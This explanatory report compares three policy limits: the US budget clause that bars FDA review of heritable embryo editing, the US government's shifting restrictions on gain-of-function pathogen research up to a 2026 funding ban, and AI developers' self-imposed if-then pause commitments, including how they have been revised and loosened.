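The United States has no law that makes heritable editing a crime. It relies on a clause of about 100 words that Congress has included in the yearly budget law for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since December 2015. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) describes how supporters first proposed the clause in June 2015, in a House bill that also called for religious experts to help review a report on embryos with three genetic parents.

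Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the agency from spending money to acknowledge an application for research in which "a human embryo is intentionally created or modified" to carry a heritable change. The text for 2027, published by the House Appropriations Committee (2026), also requires the agency to treat any such application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and a clinic that went ahead would be running an unauthorised trial.

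This funding condition is unusual because it withholds money from the regulator rather than the researcher. Private backers cannot get around it, since they cannot pay the FDA to review a forbidden application.

The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation, a treatment that Britain allows, as the health care research company Advisory Board (2019) noted. Its effect on the editing of eggs and sperm is less clear. The law professor Jacob Sherkow told Lab Manager that federal laws and budget clauses centre on the embryo and that none governs the editing of eggs and sperm. A laboratory may be free to edit sperm in a dish. But an embryo made with that sperm would seem to be one "intentionally created" with a heritable change, so the clause should still block its use in a trial.

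The clause's main weakness is that Congress must renew it every year. In 2019 some lawmakers wanted to drop it. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, argued against this because the clause kept the United States in line with most other developed countries. The House Appropriations Committee restored the clause that June by voice vote. Competition with other countries could reopen the question. Peter Marks, then a senior FDA official, said the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*.

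The clause was still in force in early December 2026, but only through a temporary law. Congress passed the FDA's last full-year budget in November 2025, and it covered the year to the end of September 2026. A stopgap law then extended government funding to December 11, as Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported. Stopgap laws normally carry over the conditions of the previous budget. In the Congressional Record (2025), for example, Congress treated an unrelated provision as "continued in effect as an authority and condition" under an earlier stopgap.

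The House has passed a 2027 budget bill that keeps the clause, as section 734. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), lawyers who follow the FDA, suggest in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the section may point to tighter restrictions later. Congress had not finished the bill by the end of November, and another stopgap, lasting until February or March, looked most likely (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress missed the December deadline, agencies would have to suspend nonessential work, so a short lapse in funding would not help a company much. A full-year law without the clause would matter far more.

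### Companies and their backers

Companies that develop ordinary gene therapies have tried to distance themselves from heritable editing. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, and two professional societies called for a ten-year international moratorium on it. Like the somatic-editing scientists of 2015, they had their own treatments to protect. They also said the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade", so by their own estimate the moratorium would expire before the research was finished.

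Several new companies disagreed. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 people, including investors, scientists and prospective parents, discussed genetic engineering and other reproductive technology. An organiser, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, hoped that more intelligent children would have a better chance of protecting humanity from AI.

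Manhattan Project, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, was the first company to announce plans for gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, a former partner of He Jiankui, told NPR (2025) that it wanted to be "the company that does this in the light". The company stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders. In March 2026 Tie launched Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September the new company was testing its technology on cells in New York.

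Tie has also looked for a way around the FDA. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* says Tie points to state "Right to Try" laws, which generally let patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. It isn't clear that these laws could apply to an embryo, and most cover only products that have passed an early clinical trial. The budget clause prevents such a trial.

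Preventive, founded by the scientist Lucas Harrington, is better funded. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Harrington argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is far easier than correcting hundreds of billions in an adult (KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*). The company says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

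Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence part of its pitch, asking on its website why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes. Its co-founder Chase Denecke has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Max Berry, of another company called Nucleostream, told the Berkeley meeting that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thought in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients, and saw "some naiveté" in the industry about the difficulties.

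Greely was harsher about applying Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things to reproduction. "The things you are breaking are babies," he said in NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025).

Supporters of the companies often cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise be born with. But in 16 of those countries, a majority called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. These answers conflict because the treatment requires research, so the survey is weak evidence of the social agreement that the first summit had asked for.

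### The Columbia study

In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University released a preprint on editing human embryos with a base editor, a more precise tool that changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands and leaves the cell to repair the break, which can delete long stretches of DNA or even cause the loss of a chromosome.

The researchers edited fertilised eggs at two places in the genome. One was PCSK9, a gene that helps to regulate cholesterol, and the other corresponded to HBG1 and HBG2, which make the fetal form of haemoglobin. They chose these genes because scientists had studied them well, and the embryos had no disease to correct. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes the results:

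- The edited embryos had no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions, and few small unintended changes.
- Embryos survived when the team delivered the editor as a protein. When it used RNA instead, they stopped developing.
- Most of the edited embryos were mosaic. The team thinks that editing would have to happen sooner, between 5 and 12 hours after fertilisation, to avoid this.

The absence of chromosome damage is an advance over ordinary CRISPR, as Moran also reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*. But mosaicism, the same obstacle the 2020 commission described, remains. The researchers themselves wrote that clinical use would be premature.

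Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Any such agreement was separate from the ban on edited births, and nobody used the Columbia embryos to start a pregnancy. The 2015 summit had accepted laboratory research on edited embryos, researchers in Oregon had done such research for years, and Chinese teams had used base editors in embryos since 2017.

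The study's funding is a better reason for unease. Because of the federal funding ban on embryo research, the team used other sources, including Genomic Prediction, which sells genetic tests for IVF embryos. Egli says that the donors consented and that two university committees reviewed the work, but the bioethicist Megan Allyse says that universities generally conduct such reviews without being legally required to. Komor called the study a gateway to enhancement. Egli disagreed, saying that the toxicity the study found would not be justified without a medical need.

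### Has the line held?

He Jiankui broke the ban on creating gene-edited babies, but the ban has survived. No births have been confirmed since the third child, and no country has expressly legalised the practice. The ban is legally stronger than it was in 2018, mainly because China has since made the practice a specific crime. The breach led governments to tighten the rule, which suggests that a single violation need not erode a ban.

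The record of births is less reassuring than the laws because outsiders have no good way to detect a case, as with cloning. The public learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A private clinic abroad and the parents who used it would have good reason to keep quiet.

Commercial pressure is also stronger than it was in 2018, and medical need does not fully explain it. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year would involve couples certain to pass the disease on to every embryo. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but a company that served only these couples would have hardly any American customers. Amato already thinks that, if editing proves safe, it could extend to couples who produce few healthy embryos. Berry went much further and told the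 Berkeley audience that germline modification is "only for enhancement". An exception for serious disease would therefore face pressure to expand from the start, because the larger market is outside it.

The technical barrier may not last either. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who used to edit embryos in Oregon, expects a well-funded company could solve mosaicism for particular diseases within a few years. Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organise all three summits, says "it's definitely getting there" on safety and effectiveness.

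The companies also face a private restriction. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A company would have to persuade the institute to change those terms, find another tool or work somewhere the patents do not apply. Preventive's team includes one of the inventors of prime editing.

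## Gain-of-function research: the funding pause, case review and the 2026 ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, such as adapting a virus to grow faster so manufacturers can make a vaccine from it. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn how a natural virus might start a pandemic. The US government paid for such experiments until 2014, mostly stopped for three years, and then resumed with case-by-case review. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for a much broader class of research.

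### The ferret studies and the voluntary halt

In 2011 two teams of flu researchers announced that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 sometimes infects people who handle poultry, and it can kill them, but it does not spread easily between people. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people because the two have similar airways, so the result suggested that H5N1 could become able to cause a human pandemic.

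GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, covers the arguments over this kind of work. Some scientists valued the ferret studies because they identified mutations that might let the wild virus spread between people. Critics worry that an altered virus could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

Early in 2012, flu researchers voluntarily stopped these experiments on H5N1. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government published new rules for work with H5N1 and other dangerous agents in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their halt.

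No law enforced this halt, as none had enforced the scientists' 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research. It covered a single virus that few laboratories were altering in this way, which probably made it easier to agree on and keep.

### The pause of 2014

The next halt came from the government, after two lapses at federal laboratories. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them, and may have exposed many workers. In July researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room instead of a secure store. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes both incidents. They showed that even government laboratories could lose track of dangerous pathogens, although neither involved gain-of-function research.

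The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on October 17. Agencies would give no new money to projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had killed roughly 10% and 35% of the people known to have caught them.

The pause covered every influenza virus, not only the deadliest strains. It left out computer modelling, experiments on isolated genes, and tests of natural viruses if the tests were unlikely to make the viruses more dangerous.

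The funding pause was close to a bright line, since it named three kinds of virus and two properties and did not weigh benefits. But applying the phrase "reasonably anticipated" required predicting the result of an experiment nobody had done yet, and in unclear cases the agency funding the research made that prediction.

The pause was also weaker for work already under way. In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped projects under government contracts, but that the pause was voluntary for projects under existing grants.

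The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and eventually counted 21. Ten of these, on flu or MERS, later received exceptions, NIH director Francis Collins told The New York Times, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. To grant an exception, the head of the funding agency had to find in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The agency that had chosen to fund a project could therefore also exempt it.

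Officials expected to finish their review in less than a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017. It was to end when the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, so it stayed in place through the delay. But no one had to show that the research had become safer, and even a lax policy would have met the condition.

To inform the new policy, NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The study compared altered viruses with natural strains and found that some changes, above all greater transmissibility, would make a laboratory accident more likely to start a pandemic.

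In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. This subset was work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board recommended a special review before funding, not a ban, and asked the government to consider ways to oversee this research regardless of who paid for it.

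### Case-by-case review

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted the new system in December 2017. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that are likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people.

1. The funding agency put a proposal through its normal scientific review.
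2. Agency staff decided whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen.
3. If so, they sent it to a review group of experts from several fields within the department.
4. The group assessed the proposal against eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the question equally well, and the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely.
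5. The group made a recommendation, which did not bind the agency.
6. The agency decided whether to fund the project and on what conditions, and reported its decision to the group and to the White House science office.

The government had replaced something close to a rule with a standard.

By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds most of this work. Two were bird flu projects from 2013 that had stopped during the pause and resumed after review in 2018. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

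Three reviews in almost five years is far fewer than the 21 projects affected in 2014. The review's narrower definition probably explains part of the difference. The pause had applied to any flu, SARS or MERS virus that became more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The review applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and it excluded surveillance and vaccine production.

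Critics also suspected that agencies were not referring everything they should. The review group could look only at what funders sent it, and GAO found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", a phrase in the referral criteria. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

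Outsiders could not easily check for missed referrals, because the department published descriptions of reviewed proposals only if an agency had decided to fund them. It also kept the group's membership secret, partly because agency staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. In January 2023 GAO recommended that the department set a clear standard for referrals and be more open about the group. According to GAO, the department had acted on neither recommendation by December 2025.

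### The EcoHealth dispute

The best-known argument over these definitions concerns EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation that used an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This argument can be examined separately from the question of where COVID-19 came from.

In 2016, during the pause, EcoHealth proposed to combine parts of bat coronaviruses with MERS and test whether the hybrids could infect animal and human cells. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that the NIH staff managing the grant referred the proposal to a committee that decided which studies fell under the pause. The staff and the committee eventually agreed that the pause did not cover it.

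The pause explicitly covered MERS, so the dispute was about what the scientists should have anticipated. A hybrid virus can be weaker than its parent viruses, and an official could believe in good faith that these hybrids would probably be no more dangerous than MERS. Critics can reply that nobody knew, and that this uncertainty was the best reason to apply the pause. A rule that applies only when experts expect a virus to become more dangerous allows the experiments whose results are hardest to predict.

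In a 2021 letter to Congress, NIH made a related argument about the later review system. It said that EcoHealth's research fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected humans. But a 2013 study had found a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells in the laboratory. Both statements can be true, since a virus that infects cells in a dish may not infect a person, but whether a project needed special review would depend on which kind of evidence counted.

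For its 2026 report, GAO used a much wider definition of "gain-of-function research of concern". It included any change to a microbe's traits that "could increase" the risk of illness or death in people, not only changes "reasonably anticipated to increase" it. Under this definition, GAO counted a 2015 study of a hybrid SARS virus.

Whether the pause failed also depends on the definition of gain-of-function research. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH kept funding such research in Wuhan during the pause and that the department's panel never vetted it after 2017. NIH would answer that neither the pause nor the panel's review applied to that work. If the critics are right, the restrictions eroded because officials narrowed the definition. Unusually, they did so without rewriting the text,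 through decisions about how to apply it that the public could not see at the time.

### The rules tighten

The Biden administration released a stricter policy in May 2024. It required special review for more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

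People on both sides thought the new policy was an improvement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's policy, gave it an A minus and complained mainly that the public would still learn too little (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who has warned against impeding useful research, thought its effect would depend on how officials interpreted it. But Britschgi points out that funding agencies still decided which experiments needed the tougher review.

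The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That January, the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules not yet in force, which left the policy's future uncertain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

On May 5 President Trump ordered a replacement through Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy and required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until then. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them to the science office for review, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The order also cut off federal funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other researchers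 called its wording vague and too broad.

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, almost none of which involved viruses. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their own projects. By Ebright's count, dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have stopped. Ebright is not neutral, and the staff may have read the definition differently. But both supporters and opponents of strict limits thought the wrong research had been suspended. A broader definition had not solved the old problem, because the order still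 relied on funding officials to identify the projects.

The science office missed its deadline of September 2, 2025, after missing an August deadline for new rules on synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts until August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether government bodies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

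### What the 2026 policy bans

The administration released the new policy on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. Research falls under the ban if it meets two tests. It must seek, achieve or carry "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

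- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life
- weakening a helpful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
- increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
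- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated.

The policy covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food supplies, materials or natural resources, and it has no list of viruses. The negative consequences can also be economic, such as lost trade in an important crop.

The ban categorically bars federal money for research that meets its definition. But the definition is closer to a standard than to a bright-line rule, because someone has to judge how large a risk is "substantial" and which consequences are "significant". Under a footnote, reviewers must also weigh the benefits of research that will contribute to drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures. The 2014 pause was narrower and easier to apply.

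A separate category covers research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with significant negative consequences. Agencies may fund it after a review confirms that it does not meet the definition of banned research. Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This partly addresses the auditors' complaint about "reasonably anticipated". However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that needs only a review.

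### Review and penalties

A project's lead scientist must decide whether the proposed research falls into either category and confirm the answer in writing. If the research might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the research, they must also write a plan to ensure that no banned research takes place.

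The agency then sends the assessment to a single independent third-party review body that serves the whole government. Its members will include specialists in biology, medicine, security, law enforcement and ethics. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

This arrangement addresses several complaints about the 2017 system:

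- Scientists must give a written answer even when they think their work is harmless, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.
- The government must name the body's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.
- The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

But calling the review body "independent" overstates the change. The funding agencies set it up, government officials will sit on it, and its recommendation still does not bind the agency that makes the grant.

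The penalties are harsher than before. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also treat compliance as material to payment under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, so falsely certifying compliance could lead to a fraud case.

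If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop it at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. The government may punish even a failure to recognise that this has happened, so some laboratories will probably avoid permitted work near the boundary.

The 2025 suspensions were still in place when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that they will end once agencies have published detailed guidance and the review body exists. NIH gave deadlines of 90 days for the review body (October 2026) and 120 days for the guidance (November 2026). As in 2014, ending the halt depends on a new review procedure.

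### The government's case and the objections

*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, by NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. Bhattacharya also wrote in The Wall Street Journal that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in an HHS statement that the government has a duty to protect Americans and should not "fund research that could put them at risk".

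Officials also argue that the old rules were too complicated. ASPR's policy page, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones.

Many scientists thought the new standard was unclear. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction between banned and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and warned that banning "swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls, said the policy could be carried out in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, thought the new one was meant to have a chilling effect.

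Some critics object to a ban in principle. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting, preventing and treating illness. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran says that existing safeguards support safe science and asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. The 2023 audit suggests one such gap, since the old review group saw only what funders chose to send it.

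The evidence on benefits is mixed. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one called the advances only incremental. Four said that it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments, and the other four disagreed. One of the sceptics argued that drug developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

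The experts agreed more about the danger, and seven of the eight thought this research can pose safety and security risks. However, the auditors' sources mostly described hypothetical accidents and attacks. Apart from the disputed case of COVID-19, they linked no outbreak to the research.

This evidence supports limits on the most dangerous experiments better than a definition covering every pathogen. A small chance of a pandemic can outweigh a modest gain in knowledge, but that argument is hard to make for slow-spreading diseases that doctors can already treat.

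### Private money and computer design

The ban is a funding condition, and federal policy does not generally cover privately funded research (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register to possess listed pathogens, whoever funds the work. The list includes the 1918 flu virus and highly pathogenic bird flu, so a private laboratory cannot legally alter those in secret. But the programme regulates how laboratories hold and handle the pathogens and does not ban gain-of-function research as such.

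Researchers cannot use private money to get around the budget clause on embryo editing, but no regulator has to approve every experiment that makes a virus more transmissible.

The U.S. Government concedes in the 2026 policy that stopping all such research by American institutions would take new legislation, and it has told a working group to explore options. For now, institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also screen their privately funded research and report any that meets the definitions, but they do not have to stop it. The policy strongly encourages but does not require institutions with no federal money to adopt similar oversight, although a refusal may count against them if they apply for federal funding later.

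This may leave only a small gap as long as most of the relevant laboratories depend on NIH. A university would risk a great deal of other research by running one privately funded experiment, while a company or foundation with its own laboratory would risk much less.

Funding conditions can also apply to foreign laboratories, which a country's criminal law normally does not cover. American money supported the 2011 ferret studies, and one of the teams worked in Rotterdam, so the conditions on its US grant applied to a Dutch laboratory.

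The policy also leaves computer work mostly unrestricted. Scientists may build models, including AI models, or use software to design new pathogens, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban applies when a scientist seeks federal money to make a pathogen that meets the definition. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

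The boundary therefore falls between designing a pathogen and making it, so control over synthetic DNA matters more. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require screening of online DNA orders. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. A screening law could also cover buyers who have never applied for a federal grant.

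### From loosening to tightening

The government loosened its restrictions in 2017 but later made them stricter than they had been during the pause, so replacing a firm limit with case-by-case review did not lead to steadily weaker rules. The COVID-19 pandemic gave officials a strong political reason to reconsider, and critics could point to specific faults in the existing system, including the vague test for referrals and the secrecy about reviewers.

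The change was also easy to make. The executive branch wrote the pause, the 2017 review system, the 2024 policy and the 2026 ban, and none needed a vote in Congress on its text. A future administration could loosen the ban just as easily, openly or by reading "substantial risk" narrowly. The science office must review the policy at least every four years, which gives each new president an occasion to change it.

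Members of Congress have proposed more durable arrangements. A Senate bill from February 2025 would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. Two bills from March 2025, one in each chamber, would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. All three bills still operate through federal funding, so none would prohibit a privately funded experiment at an institution that does not seek federal grants.

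## AI companies' promises to pause

Federal officials wrote the American limits on gain-of-function research, and laboratories had to follow them. In AI, the companies that build the most capable models wrote the first limits themselves. They published these limits as safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds any. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025.

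These frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated step, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The bans in biology applied from the day they were adopted, but an if-then commitment forbids nothing until a model reaches the threshold. A company can therefore make the promise while its models are weak and give up little until it has a powerful model that it wants to sell.

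### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote one of the earliest frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a promise about training.

1. **Threshold.** The policy named dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A model with such an ability needed the "ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of protections against theft. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level.)
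2. **Test.** Anthropic would monitor each new model during pretraining, the initial stage of training, and compare it with the model that already needed the standard. Separately, it would consider a full assessment due when a model had improved enough on automated tests in risky subjects, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. "Enough" meant a gain equal to four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.
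3. **Response.** If the new model was at least as capable as the earlier one, Anthropic would pause training until it had put the protections in place and established that they were sufficient.

Anthropic's promised pause was close to a bright line, because the company could not weigh it against the benefits of continuing. Deciding whether the pause applied took more judgement, and Anthropic itself designed, ran and interpreted the tests. Funding agencies had a similar double role in 2014, when they decided whether the virus projects they paid for fell under the government's pause.

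### The 2023 promise and its first revision

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policy covered catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

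Anthropic promised to pause scaling (training more powerful models), delay releasing new models, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, but Anthropic could rewrite the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

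Anthropic weakened its pause clause in the first major revision, in October 2024. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change these policies, compares the old and new wording. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and one other officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance.

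Anthropic published a list of changes with that revision, but Zhu found no mention of this one. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 still contained the narrower promise about training, so Anthropic had not abandoned pausing. But weaker wording had eroded a general duty to pause into a duty to reduce risk by means that two executives could choose, and readers of the company's own account would not have known.

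### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI included the clause in its list of changes, which Anthropic had not done with its 2024 change.

OpenAI's clause is a relaxation condition. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA also had one, but it required new information about the hazard. OpenAI's depends on what a competitor has done, so it can be met even if the danger has not decreased. The argument for it is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less once the public can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere.

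If several companies have such clauses, one careless release lets a second company loosen its safeguards, and the second company's next release can then justify a third in doing the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. Google DeepMind also revised its framework in 2025 to let the added risk relative to competitors inform its deployment decisions.

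Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the company's unilateral pause commitments and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. An appendix on commitments related to competitors includes a promise to delay, but only if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the settings it learns in training) in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

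Anthropic explained the change at length, saying that it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but "still achievable in the current environment", and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. It also said that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. By the definitions used for the biological bans, removing the unilateral pause was mostly open repeal, because Anthropic withdrew its own rule and gave reasons. But critics can fairly object to the timing, since a promise to pause is most useful at the higher levels and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching them.

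### The case for and against going alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the strategy behind these choices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A careful company at the front can also attract staff and customers, whom rivals then try to win back by copying its safety practices, a process Amodei calls a "Race to the Top".

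RogerDearnaley put numbers to the reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone is a bad bet, even for someone appalled by a 20% chance of disaster.

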